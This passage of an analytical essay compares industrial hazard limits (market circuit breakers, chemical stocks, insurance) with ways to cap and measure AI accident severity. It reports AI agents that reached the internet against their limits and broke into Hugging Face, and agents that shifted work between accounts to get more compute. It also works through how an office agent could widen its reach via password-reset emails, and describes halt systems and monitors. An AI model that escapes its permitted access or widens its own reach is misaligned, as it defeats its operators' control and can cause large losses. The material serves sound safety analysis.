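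These rules are largely a response to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell to about 9 percent below the previous day's close, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. The market-wide breaker did not trigger, because its thresholds were then falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent in the Dow, according to the SEC. Even a 10 percent fall would not have stopped trading so late in the afternoon. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems automatically paused trading in one stock-index futures contract for five seconds, which seems to have helped, as prices began to recover soon afterwards.

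Exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares that June and replaced them with price bands starting in 2013. That year they also lowered the market-wide thresholds and switched to the S&P 500, which covers far more companies. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) notes that some stock-index futures have the same 7, 13 and 20 percent limits. Without matching limits, traders who could not sell shares could sell futures instead, and the fall might continue there.

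The new market-wide breaker had its first real test in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. Backpack Learn's *Circuit Breakers & Volatility Controls* counts four Level 1 halts in ten days and takes them as proof that breakers work. They are weaker evidence than that, because nobody can observe what those four days would have been like without the halts. Prices kept falling after the first three halts, and the S&P 500 closed down 7.6, 9.5 and 12.0 percent on those days. But the index never reached the 13 percent threshold, and a working group that reviewed the halts for the exchanges concluded that they had calmed the market.

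Market-wide trading halts remain rare in the United States. As of July 2025, the most recent case was the 2020 crash (Butler, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers Explained*). In November 2026 the S&P 500 fell 3.7 percent in a day (Troise and Veiga, *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*, 2026), a little over half the fall needed for a Level 1 halt. South Korea's exchange halted trading for 20 minutes in July 2026 after its main index fell more than 8 percent (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026).

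Circuit breakers slow a market's fall but do not limit its total size. Each day's thresholds are based on the previous day's closing price, so a market that closed at the 20 percent threshold five days in a row would lose 67 percent of its value.

### Whether traders rush to beat a halt

A circuit breaker could cause the fall it is supposed to interrupt. Traders who expect a halt may sell early for fear of being unable to later, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam set out the theory in a 1994 paper, *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*.

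In the best-known example, from January 2016, a new circuit breaker in China stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies, moved 5 percent, and ended trading for the day at 7 percent. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the breaker's first day in use, and again on 7 January, when it fell from the first to the second within a few minutes of trading resuming. That session lasted about half an hour, and the regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

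The design gave sellers good reason to hurry, because after the first halt a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day. The first two American thresholds are six points apart, and reaching the second brings only another short pause. But investors also had other reasons to sell that month, including worries about China's currency. On 11 January, with no breaker in force, the index fell by about 5 percent again.

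Studies of individual shares disagree. Cho and colleagues (2003) found that under Taiwan's daily price limits, prices moved faster as they approached the upper limit. They found only weak evidence of this at the lower limit, where a theory of panicked selling would most predict it. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no such acceleration in Spain, where reaching a limit led only to a short auction. Traders may hurry when a halt would lock them in for a long time and mostly ignore a brief one, which would fit both results. The evidence is too thin to be confident of this, partly because whatever pushed a share close to its limit would usually keep moving its price anyway.

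### Balances, permissions and rollouts

Operators of AI agents and cloud services use several kinds of caps. Some are nearly inherent, because the money or permission isn't there to misuse, while others are active safeguards that have to work when needed.

| Limit | Effect on the loss | Closer to | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid balance with no credit | Caps the money the program can spend | Inherent | The account tops itself up automatically |
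| Permission never granted | Rules out one kind of harm | Inherent | The program obtains another account's permission |
| Isolated cells, meaning separate copies of a service | Caps the share of users one fault can affect | Inherent, if the cells share nothing | One controller or update reaches several cells |
| Spending limit on a credit account | Caps exposure | Active | The meter runs late |
| Rate limit | Caps the rate of loss | Active | Nobody stops the program |
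| Staged rollout | Caps how many machines a new fault affects at first | Active | The fault appears only after the last stage |
| Halt order | Shortens the loss | Active | Nobody gives the order |

The line between a limited inventory and a safeguard is less sharp for software than for chemicals. When a prepaid balance reaches zero, the provider's software must still refuse the next payment. Even so, an agent with $500 on a prepaid card and no other funds is close to a tank holding a known weight of chlorine. The cap covers only money, so the agent could still delete a database.

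A spending limit can look just as firm but be much weaker. If an agent spends $50 a minute against a $1,000 limit, and the provider updates its meter every six hours, the agent could spend $18,000 before the meter showed the overspending. A rate limit of 100 payments a minute, each no larger than $50, allows a loss of $5,000 a minute, or $14.4 million over an unattended 48-hour weekend.

In a staged rollout, engineers install a change on a few machines first and wait before installing it on more. If the maker in Arnold and Toner's taxi scenario had first updated 100 of its 10,000 taxis, the fault would have caused about 1 percent as many collisions, provided someone noticed it before the next stage. Knight also installed its new code in stages, beginning on 27 July. But the exchange programme that used the flag did not start until 1 August, so engineers had little or no chance to see the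 fault during the earlier stages.

A failure at OpenAI in December 2024 shows that dividing computers into separate clusters may not limit the damage from a software change. The company ran hundreds of clusters, but it rolled out new monitoring software across all of them. According to OpenAI, every one of its services was badly degraded or unavailable at some point during a period of more than four hours.

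The second failure, in July 2025, began with a faulty change to a cluster that mainly managed low-priority work. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* explains that the cluster also managed some of the work for paying customers and ChatGPT's search. Anyone relying on the "low priority" description would have underestimated what the fault could affect.

### A 35-second halt at OpenAI

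In November 2026, four months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI described a system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes the figure among its safeguards, and *Control Room*, also from OpenAI, describes the system.

OpenAI's Control Room system checks whether a job still has permission to run before its model can produce more output. Halting a job can take up to 35 seconds because of stored copies of earlier permissions, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). OpenAI hopes to make the halt immediate. The system covers all research jobs on OpenAI's most advanced models, while its public services have separate arrangements.

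If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests by default. This makes the halt less likely to fail than Knight's $2 million limit, which did nothing when it was needed. The halt is still an active cap, because a person or a monitoring program first has to trigger it.

At Knight's average rate of loss, 35 seconds would cost about $6 million. The formula's result is less reassuring if the harm is growing. An outbreak that spread at the Slammer worm's initial rate would grow about 17-fold in that time.

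Detection time matters far more for slower accidents. OpenAI began shutting down its test runs 11 days after the July agents reached the internet, and an instant halt would have made almost no difference to that delay. Control Room now works with models that monitor other models and can pause a job themselves, which should shorten detection time. How much depends on how often the monitors miss something, which the 35-second figure doesn't measure.

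OpenAI has also added a limit closer to the inherent kind. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that a job also stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. The automatic stop is sensible because the July agents were not supposed to have internet access either.

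### Caps that measure the wrong thing or don't add up

A cap can work as designed and still fail to limit a loss. The exchanges' breakers measured prices, but the danger to Knight came from how much it had bought and sold. Price bands measure how quickly one share's price moves, so a price that rises 1 percent every five minutes will be about 9 percent higher after 45 minutes without coming near a 5 percent band. Knight was also buying some shares and selling others, so it could build up enormous positions without moving the whole market by 7 percent.

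Limits on separate accounts can also add up to far more than anyone intended. If a company gives each of 1,000 agents a daily limit of $500, together they can lose $500,000 a day. A company that could not survive such a loss needs a single limit on total losses across all accounts. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups but no automatic limit for the whole firm.

Its group limits also excluded unfilled orders. A trading group with a $2 million limit, $1.5 million in shares and $5 million in unfilled orders would appear to be within its limit, even though it would hold $6.5 million in shares if all the orders were filled.

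Cooperating agents make this harder to prevent because they can move work from one account to another, as the July agents did when computing power ran short. An operator could avoid this by setting one budget for everything the agents might share, but would need to know which agents can communicate.

### Harm that continues after the halt

When Knight stopped sending orders, it still had $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. Its loss depended on the prices at which it could close them, and each 1 percent worsening in those prices would have cost about $66 million more. A halt limits the size of a position, but the position's value still changes with the market.

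Restarting can cause damage too. OpenAI describes an incident in which a circuit breaker paused some of the systems that assign computers to models. Other automatic systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the breaker released, all the changes ran at once and took many of the programs running the models out of service, disrupting several models for about 30 minutes.

Halting an agent's output doesn't recall an email or payment it has already sent, or stop a program it left running on someone else's computer. In a physical plant, halting the software may also be the wrong response. If an AI system has opened the vents on a chlorine tank, cutting off its output could leave them open. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what position each valve should move to when the software stops, and fit a spring or other mechanism that can move it there without the software.

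## Ways to measure an AI system's hazard inventory

Step 4 of the argument holds that nobody can compute a useful ceiling for an AI system before an accident. That might be true only because nobody has settled on what to measure. Physical inventories are useful to engineers for four reasons:

- Someone can measure the stock before an accident, for example by reading a gauge.
- The stocks in separate tanks add up to a total for the site.
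- A known relation links the stock to the harm. For a poison, the number of lethal doses is an upper limit on deaths, even if it predicts them badly.
- Designers can reduce the stock, which lowers the limit.

Some physical stocks fail at least one of the four tests. Nobody at Oppau knew how destructive the silo's contents could be, and a litre of smallpox virus is hardly more dangerous than a drop. A measure for AI could therefore be flawed and still be as good as some that safety engineers already use.

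### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

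The thresholds determine which models the rules cover, as the Seveso thresholds do for chemical sites. They don't estimate how much harm a model could do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy, and rough thresholds may be good enough for that. They would matter more if they also determined who had to meet mandatory safety standards. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out California's next steps towards such standards.

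Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure covers later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter in the thread, points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26 operations.

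Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. David Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, had objected a few days earlier that a 10^25 threshold would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) notes that this threshold is about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOPs weakens that comparison, because some leading models used less than ten times the proposed threshold, but it doesn't address the concern about costs.

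A fixed threshold also allows more capable models as training methods improve. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 make the same amount of computing about three times as effective. If so, a developer who once needed 3 × 10^26 operations to train a given model now needs 10^26. It is as if a tonne of chlorine had become three times as toxic while the legal limit stayed the same. Adding up the operations used to train different models isn't useful either, because two models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations each are not equivalent to one trained with 10^26.

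OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) replies in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Three versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability but had nearly the same pretraining loss, so a limit on loss would have treated them the same.

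### Running capacity

Running capacity is the number of copies of a model that a developer's chips can run, multiplied by the speed of each.

The hardware guesses in the LessWrong thread are enough for a rough estimate. Nesov suggests that some Claude models might have been trained on about 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at perhaps 40 percent of full speed, and that the models might use 450 billion of their internal numbers to produce each token (a piece of text a little shorter than a word). An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Each of these internal numbers is used in one multiplication and one addition per token.

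| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 25,000 chips × 10^15 × 40% | 10^19 operations a second |
| Time to perform 10^26 operations | 10^7 seconds, or about four months |
| Operations per token (2 × 450 billion) | 9 × 10^11 |
| Tokens a second from all the chips | about 11 million |
| Copies, if each produces 50 tokens a second | about 220,000 |

So the chips that trained such a model could run about 220,000 copies of it. The true number is probably lower, because chips generating text spend much of their time fetching the model from memory. At 10 percent of full speed, they would run about 55,000 copies.

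Running capacity passes three of the tests fairly well. Developers can count their chips, add them up after adjusting for type, and choose to own fewer. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log every hour of chip use by type of work. They argue that thorough audits could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives some figures on how the company allocates its computing.

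Running capacity doesn't measure how severe a single incident could be. Suppose 220,000 agents each try one break-in a minute and one attempt in a million succeeds, giving about 13 successes an hour. Halving the number of chips would halve the successes, but the worst single break-in would be just as bad. Running capacity does help to estimate how fast harm could grow, and therefore how quickly a halt has to work.

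The copies' tasks also matter. In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, a company that slows its development uses 20 percent of its computing for research into new capabilities, instead of 66 percent, and 51 percent to serve customers. Its running capacity is unchanged, but far more of it may now be connected to other people's accounts and equipment.

### Reach, item by item

An agent's reach is closer to what a hazard inventory measures. An operator can list the agent's permissions, the passwords and keys it holds, the money it can spend and the equipment it can control. Some entries have a clear relation to harm. An agent with access to $5,000 can lose up to $5,000, and if it controls a chlorine valve, engineers have already calculated the limit for the tank. Confidential files are harder to value because the harm depends on who gets them.

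An inventory's total can be smaller or larger than the sum of its entries. Two agents that share an account holding $1 million can lose $1 million between them, not $2 million. But if one agent can only enter payments and another can only approve them, neither can lose any money alone, while together they can empty the account.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, by Robert Williams and Roman Yampolskiy, assesses such a list by treating the worst a malicious person could do with each item as the upper limit on the harm from that item. Most accidents should cause far less harm than this limit, because few involve anyone trying to cause harm. Only 8 of the 92 AI incidents Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed involved any malice.

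The cap still depends on judgment. In Williams and Yampolskiy's example, an AI controls the cooling of a nuclear plant. One analyst assumes that the backup cooling will work and puts the maximum at a day's lost production. Another assumes that the backup fails but the containment holds, so the plant loses its core. A third assumes that the containment fails too and counts harm to millions of people. EPA's rule that only passive barriers count would exclude the first estimate, but Williams and Yampolskiy set no such rule. They also accept that a superhuman AI might do more damage than their imagined human attacker, so the cap is closer to a maximum credible accident than to a strict upper limit.

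The scheme also rates the system around the AI. Coupling describes how closely the parts depend on one another. Tight coupling combined with complex interactions gives a high risk of the kind of accident Perrow described. A separate table combines the energy in the system with the knowledge gap, which is large when people use a technology widely before they understand it well:

| Energy level | Examples | Small or medium knowledge gap | Large knowledge gap |
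|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Household appliances, computers | Low damage, reaching users and other staff | Medium damage, reaching future generations |
| Medium | Transport, small factories, mines | Medium damage, reaching bystanders | High damage, reaching future generations |
| High | Nuclear power, spaceflight, some chemical plants | High damage, reaching bystanders | Catastrophic damage, reaching future generations |

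The energy scale suits machinery much better than software. NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage, though it affected computers, which are in the lowest energy class. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users manipulated into posting hate speech in 2016, gets the worst rating for accident risk but the mildest for damage to others. This difference is reasonable if coupling mainly affects how easily accidents happen, but it means that a high coupling rating doesn't imply a high limit on accident severity.

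### An office agent, with sums

Suppose a company with 30 staff gives an agent access to its bills, files, email and heating. Following Williams and Yampolskiy, we can estimate the worst a malicious person could do with each:

| What the agent controls | Worst misuse | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid account for bills | Pays out the whole balance | $20,000 |
| Company card | Spends up to the limit | $10,000 |
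| Shared files, backed up weekly | Deletes them, and 30 people redo five days' work at $400 a day each | $60,000 |
| Heating | Turns it off in a frost, and the pipes burst | $50,000 |
| Company email | Sends false invoices, and 40 customers each pay $5,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | | $340,000 |

Williams and Yampolskiy don't add up their own estimates, and one of their examples shows how adding can overstate the worst case. For HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, they put the maximum loss from the life support at $10 billion and four lives, and give the same figure for navigation. Adding the two would count the crew's deaths twice. The losses in the office don't overlap, so their sum is a fair estimate of the worst case, provided the list is complete.

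The sum is too low if the agent can gain permissions. Other services send their password-reset links to the company's mailbox, which the agent can read, so it could get into the main bank account, which holds $900,000, and the heating supplier's control page, which covers 60 other buildings. At $50,000 per building, burst pipes there would cost $3 million. The total is now $4.24 million, more than 12 times the first estimate, although every figure in the first table was correct.

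An analyst can deal with this by adding whatever each item on the list could unlock, then whatever those things could unlock, until the list stops growing. In this office it might stop quickly, and the company could shorten it by sending reset links somewhere the agent can't read. For an agent that can find unknown security flaws, the list may have no obvious end, because nobody can list undiscovered flaws. Since the break-in at Hugging Face, it is no longer safe to assume, as Williams and Yampolskiy did in 2021, that the harm the most capable agents can do is limited to the power people put directly in their control.

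### Dangerous capabilities

Developers' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do. They specify in advance which capabilities, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons, would pose an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one kind of test, in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. The developer compares the two groups' success rates.

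If 5 novices in 100 succeed without the model and 20 in 100 succeed with it, the model has quadrupled the success rate. That result doesn't measure how many people an attack could kill, which depends mostly on the pathogen and on how people respond. Capability thresholds are therefore more like the biosafety categories for pathogens than like a stock of chlorine. They help a developer decide how strictly to contain a model, but they can't be added together and don't measure how severe the worst case would be.

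*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure as they improve. Outsiders have less access to the evidence, too. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check them directly, as an inspector can check the level in a tank.

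A test that finds no dangerous capability is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, rely too much on tests at release. Aerospace engineers also test their aircraft, but they base the case for safety on decisions made throughout the design. The 20,000 uneventful blasts at Oppau were in effect tests, and they stopped being informative once the plant changed its drying process. Earlier tests of an AI model have the same problem once its developer retrains it or gives it new tools.

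Developers can reduce a model's dangerous capabilities by design, for instance by changing what it learns in training. If they instead leave a capability in place and train the model to refuse to use it, the refusal is an engineered cap.

### Users and dependent systems

The number of people or organisations that rely on a system is the nearest equivalent of an exposed population. This number is large for AI. Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, cites a McKinsey figure that 88 percent of organisations report using AI regularly. But a firm that uses AI to tidy up its emails and a hospital that uses it to schedule surgery each count as one user, even though the hospital depends on it much more.

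The total number of users is also uncertain. One person may have several accounts, and one account may serve a whole company. Radar Digital reported in December 2026 that OpenAI faced questions over its count of 1.2 billion ChatGPT users. Even an exact count would be a poor guide to harm, just as the size of a blackout is a poor guide to deaths, because so much depends on how long the outage lasts and who has a backup. A more useful figure for an outage would be the number of users with no alternative, multiplied by how long they would be without the service. Operators can reduce this figure by keeping a second supplier or a manual procedure.

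### What insurers count, and what they exclude

Insurers estimate probable maximum loss, the largest loss that one event is likely to cause, usually assuming that some protection works. A factory worth $100 million with a good fire wall across the middle might have a probable maximum loss of $50 million. The factory could still lose the full $100 million, so this measure, like the maximum credible accident, can be lower than the largest possible loss.

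An accumulation limit is the most an insurer is willing to lose on all its policies from a single event. Suppose an insurer sells AI cover to 500 firms, up to $2 million for each, and 200 of them use the same model. A defect in that model could cost the insurer $400 million. If its accumulation limit is $100 million, it can cover only 50 firms that use the model. Property insurers limit their total cover for houses on one flood plain in the same way. With AI, the insurer first has to find out which model each customer's software uses, and a customer who buys the software from someone else may not know.

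This is a good way of counting because it adds together losses that could share a cause. But it doesn't give an upper limit on harm, because a $2 million policy limit caps only what the insurer pays. The policyholder or the victims bear any further loss.

Many insurers are now avoiding the calculation. Standard forms that exclude generative AI from American general liability policies became available in January 2026 (Recamara, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*, 2026). By November, similar exclusions were spreading through professional liability policies, and most customers had not checked their cover (Lucas, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, 2026). Other policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputed claims in a market with no clear standard (Rosanes, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, 2026). The chief executive of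 the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

Insurers may exclude a risk because they have too little data to price it, or because too many customers could claim at once, so their exclusion of AI losses doesn't prove that those losses have no ceiling. Ordinary home insurance excludes nuclear accidents, even though a reactor's inventory is among the best known of any hazard.

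*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that insurers typically exclude catastrophic risks. It proposes that lawmakers require major AI developers to insure against these risks through a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. (The author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.) A mutual with only a few members could not spread a very large loss widely. Its main benefit would probably be to give each member a reason to inspect the others.

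### Instance, deployment, model or developer

Every measure so far also needs a unit. EPA counts the largest vessel and Seveso the whole site, and for AI the choice makes an even bigger difference. Suppose 5,000 companies run the office agent above, each with limits that add up to $340,000, and the developer has a second model with just as many customers:

| Unit | Fault that could affect all of it at once | Largest loss |
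|---|---|---|
| One instance | A misleading email that the agent believes | $340,000 |
| One deployment of ten instances sharing the same accounts | A wrong setting at the company | $340,000 |
| One model, with 5,000 deployments | A defect in the model | $1.7 billion |
| One developer, with two such models | A faulty update to software that both models use | $3.4 billion |

Hazard inventory should be measured across everything that a single fault can affect at once. This is often every copy of a model, since they all have the same defects, but a bad setting may affect only one company. A fault at a cloud provider can affect several developers that rent computers from it, so even a single developer can be too small a unit.

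The choice has legal consequences. SB 53 applies its compute threshold to a model, but it defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or badly hurts over 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). No office in the example could lose close to $1 billion, but all 5,000 together could lose more than that, which would meet the test if a court accepted that simultaneous losses with one cause were a single incident.

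### Why one number is not enough

A large model on an isolated computer may be able to do very little harm, while a small program that controls a chlorine valve could kill hundreds of people. Ranking the two by compute would put them in the wrong order, and ranking them by money at risk or number of users would leave out the danger from the chlorine. Even chemical engineers need two numbers for a poison, how many lethal doses there are and how many people are in range, and the Seveso directive requires separate sums for different types of hazard.

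Kaplan's proposal, as Radar Digital summarises it, likewise combines several measures: what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work AI does in building new models. The objection is that a law needs a trigger everyone can apply in the same way, and companies could dispute how to weigh several measures. That is a good reason to keep a compute threshold for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but not for treating the threshold as an estimate of severity.

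A list of what the system can reach is the best candidate for that estimate, and it is often good enough to refute step 4 if the system's connections are fixed. The list is inadequate when reach can grow, and the other measures don't make up for this because none of them limits what a single copy could eventually affect.

| Measure | Can someone measure it beforehand? | Does it add up? | Is its relation to harm known? | Can designers reduce it? |
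|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical stock | Yes | Yes, within one type of hazard | Yes, as an upper limit | Yes |
| Training compute | Yes, but mainly the developer | Not usefully | No | Yes, but harm may not fall with it |
| Running capacity | Yes | Yes | Only for the speed of harm | Yes |
| Reach, with fixed permissions | Mostly | After allowing for overlaps and combinations | Yes for money, less so for data | Yes |
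| Reach that can grow | No | No | No | Partly, through isolation |
| Dangerous capabilities | Partly, and with growing difficulty | No | Only roughly | Partly |
| Users and dependent systems | Roughly | After removing duplicates | Depends on duration and alternatives | Yes |
| Probable maximum loss | As an estimate | Yes, if the insurer knows what its customers share | For likely losses, not the worst possible | Yes |

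## What follows for forecasts of AI accidents

Nobody can yet calculate a useful ceiling on accident severity for an AI agent whose reach can grow, so forecasters can't use industrial records to set one. Those records may still help predict severity, depending on which number a forecaster needs, although step 5 of the argument rules this out.

### When a missing ceiling changes the forecast

Suppose a forecaster considers only AI accidents that kill at least 10 people and assumes that their death tolls follow a truncated power law. The forecaster first sets the maximum at 10,000 deaths, then loses confidence in that figure and raises it to a billion.

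| | α = 0.7, maximum 10,000 | α = 0.7, maximum 1 billion | α = 1.5, maximum 10,000 | α = 1.5, maximum 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median deaths | 27 | 27 | 16 | 16 |
| Chance that an accident kills more than 50 | 32% | 32% | 9% | 9% |
| Average deaths | 163 | 5,840 | 29 | 30 |
| Chance that an accident kills more than 10,000 | 0 | 1 in 126 | 0 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Chance of at least one such accident in 100 | 0 | 55% | 0 | 0.3% |

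If α is 0.7, raising the maximum increases the average death toll 36-fold. Accidents that kill more than 10,000 people account for about 97 percent of the new average, but a sample of 100 accidents has a 45 percent chance of including none of them. If α is 1.5, the average barely changes. In both cases, though, if the worst accident on record killed just under 10,000 people, raising the maximum makes a far deadlier one possible.

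The ceiling therefore doesn't affect forecasts of whether the next serious accident will pass 50 deaths, the threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but it greatly affects forecasts of total harm unless α is well above 1. There are too few deadly AI accidents to estimate α directly, and borrowing a value from industry means assuming that AI accidents vary in size for similar reasons. Estimates for other kinds of accident are often below 1, such as 0.7 for large nuclear losses, so a forecaster who borrows one should expect the missing ceiling to matter for total harm.

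### Whether to keep industrial accidents as a reference class

A forecaster could ignore the industrial record altogether. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) attributes a similar view to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who it says treat AI as so new that safety methods must start from scratch. The paper rejects this view, but one of its examples shows why someone might hold it. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX 8 airliner was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker aircraft. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. If the record of one aircraft can mislead people about another, the record of chemical plants could easily mislead them about AI agents.

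Kroll and colleagues study industrial disasters for their causes. They argue that people knew about the hazards before Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger but did not act on them. They see the same conditions in technology companies, including constant rush, weak internal controls and a culture of "no bad news". These lessons don't depend on how many people an accident could kill.

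It is hard to estimate the frequency of AI accidents from the industrial record because the record doesn't show which unit of AI use should count as the equivalent of a plant. Suppose one chemical plant in 10,000 has a serious accident each year. Applying that rate to 200,000 running copies of a model predicts 20 accidents a year, but applying it to the 5,000 companies that use those copies predicts one every two years.

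The record is most useful when software runs a known physical plant, such as the power plants that Arnold and Toner worry about, because engineers may already have calculated a limit on how severe an accident there could be. Past death tolls from similar plants are also relevant, but they reflect the share of hazardous material released when pipes broke or tired operators made mistakes. A faulty program might open every valve at once, which would bring the typical accident closer to the limit without raising it.

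For an agent with broader access, a forecaster can mix industrial accidents with pandemics, cyberattacks and other classes that lack a comparable limit. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) favours a similarly "pluralist" approach to the law, matching each legal instrument to the kind of harm it handles best. Suppose the forecaster keeps α at 0.7 and gives 90 percent of the weight to a maximum of 10,000 deaths and 10 percent to a maximum of a billion. The average is then 0.9 × 163 + 0.1 × 5,840, or about 730 deaths, and four-fifths of it comes from the billion-death maximum. Mixing is probably the best option for such agents, but the result depends mainly on how the classes are weighted, which can't be determined from accident records.

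### Freitas-Groff's reference classes for AGI

A mixture can produce a very wide range of forecasts. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects reference classes for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans. Most of them concern the chance of human extinction, and others concern how much of the world's resources AI would control. These are the main figures for a 50-year period:

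| Reference class | Weighted mean (range) | Reason to use it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| More intelligent species: share of other species they wipe out | 6.7% (0–67%) | People often compare AGI with humanity's effect on animals | AGI might not cause extinction in the ways that species do |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% (0–0.056%) | They give a benchmark for a threat that rests largely on intuitive arguments | AGI can pursue goals, so it may do more damage than an accident |
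| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% (0.6–6.3%) | AGI most obviously belongs here | "Threatening" is subjective, and nobody has ever observed human extinction |
| AI systems to date: chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0.07% (0–0.10%) | It is perhaps the next most natural class | The extrapolations are hard to defend |
| Products: share with a serious defect | 2.3% (almost 0–58.5%) | Data are available | Faulty cars and drugs are probably very different from misaligned AGI |
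| Governments and companies: share of resources they control | 20% (4.7–50%) | Organised groups are in a sense superintelligent compared with individuals | It is hard to separate what a group owns from what its members own |

Depending on how the classes are combined, the estimated chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the estimated share of human resources under AGI control ranges from 5 to 60 percent. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to intelligent species, followed by known extinction threats. The list does not include industrial accidents, and the closest class to them is defective products.

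The figure for earlier inventions shows how much such numbers can depend on a starting assumption. The calculation starts with the equivalent of half an extinction in one trial, then adds past inventions, none of which caused an extinction. With 81 inventions, the result is 0.5 ÷ 82, or 0.61 percent, which matches the lowest estimate in that row.

For current AI systems, the estimate depends on the far end of a severity distribution. Freitas-Groff extrapolates from "critical" incidents to 8 billion deaths and calls the result tenuous and a "poor fit". The caution is justified. If a power law starts at 10 deaths and never ends, the chance that an accident kills 8 billion people is 1 in 1.7 million with α = 0.7 and 1 in 23 trillion with α = 1.5. (There may also be a slip in the arithmetic, since the geometric mean given for this class, 0.139 percent, is higher than the largest estimate in it.)

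Critics of this method complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that listing the comparisons at least shows which one a high or low forecast relies on. A forecaster who worries most about AGI is probably relying on what humans did to other large animals, which doesn't involve chemical stocks or the limits they place on an accident's severity.

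### Normal accidents

Comparisons between industrial disasters and AI most often rely on Perrow's theory of normal accidents. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Federico Bianchi, Amanda Cercas Curry and Dirk Hovy use it to argue that a major AI accident is only a matter of time. They add two factors to Perrow's complexity and coupling. AI is easily available, and it is incomplete, in that models work only up to a certain accuracy and often fail in unfamiliar conditions.

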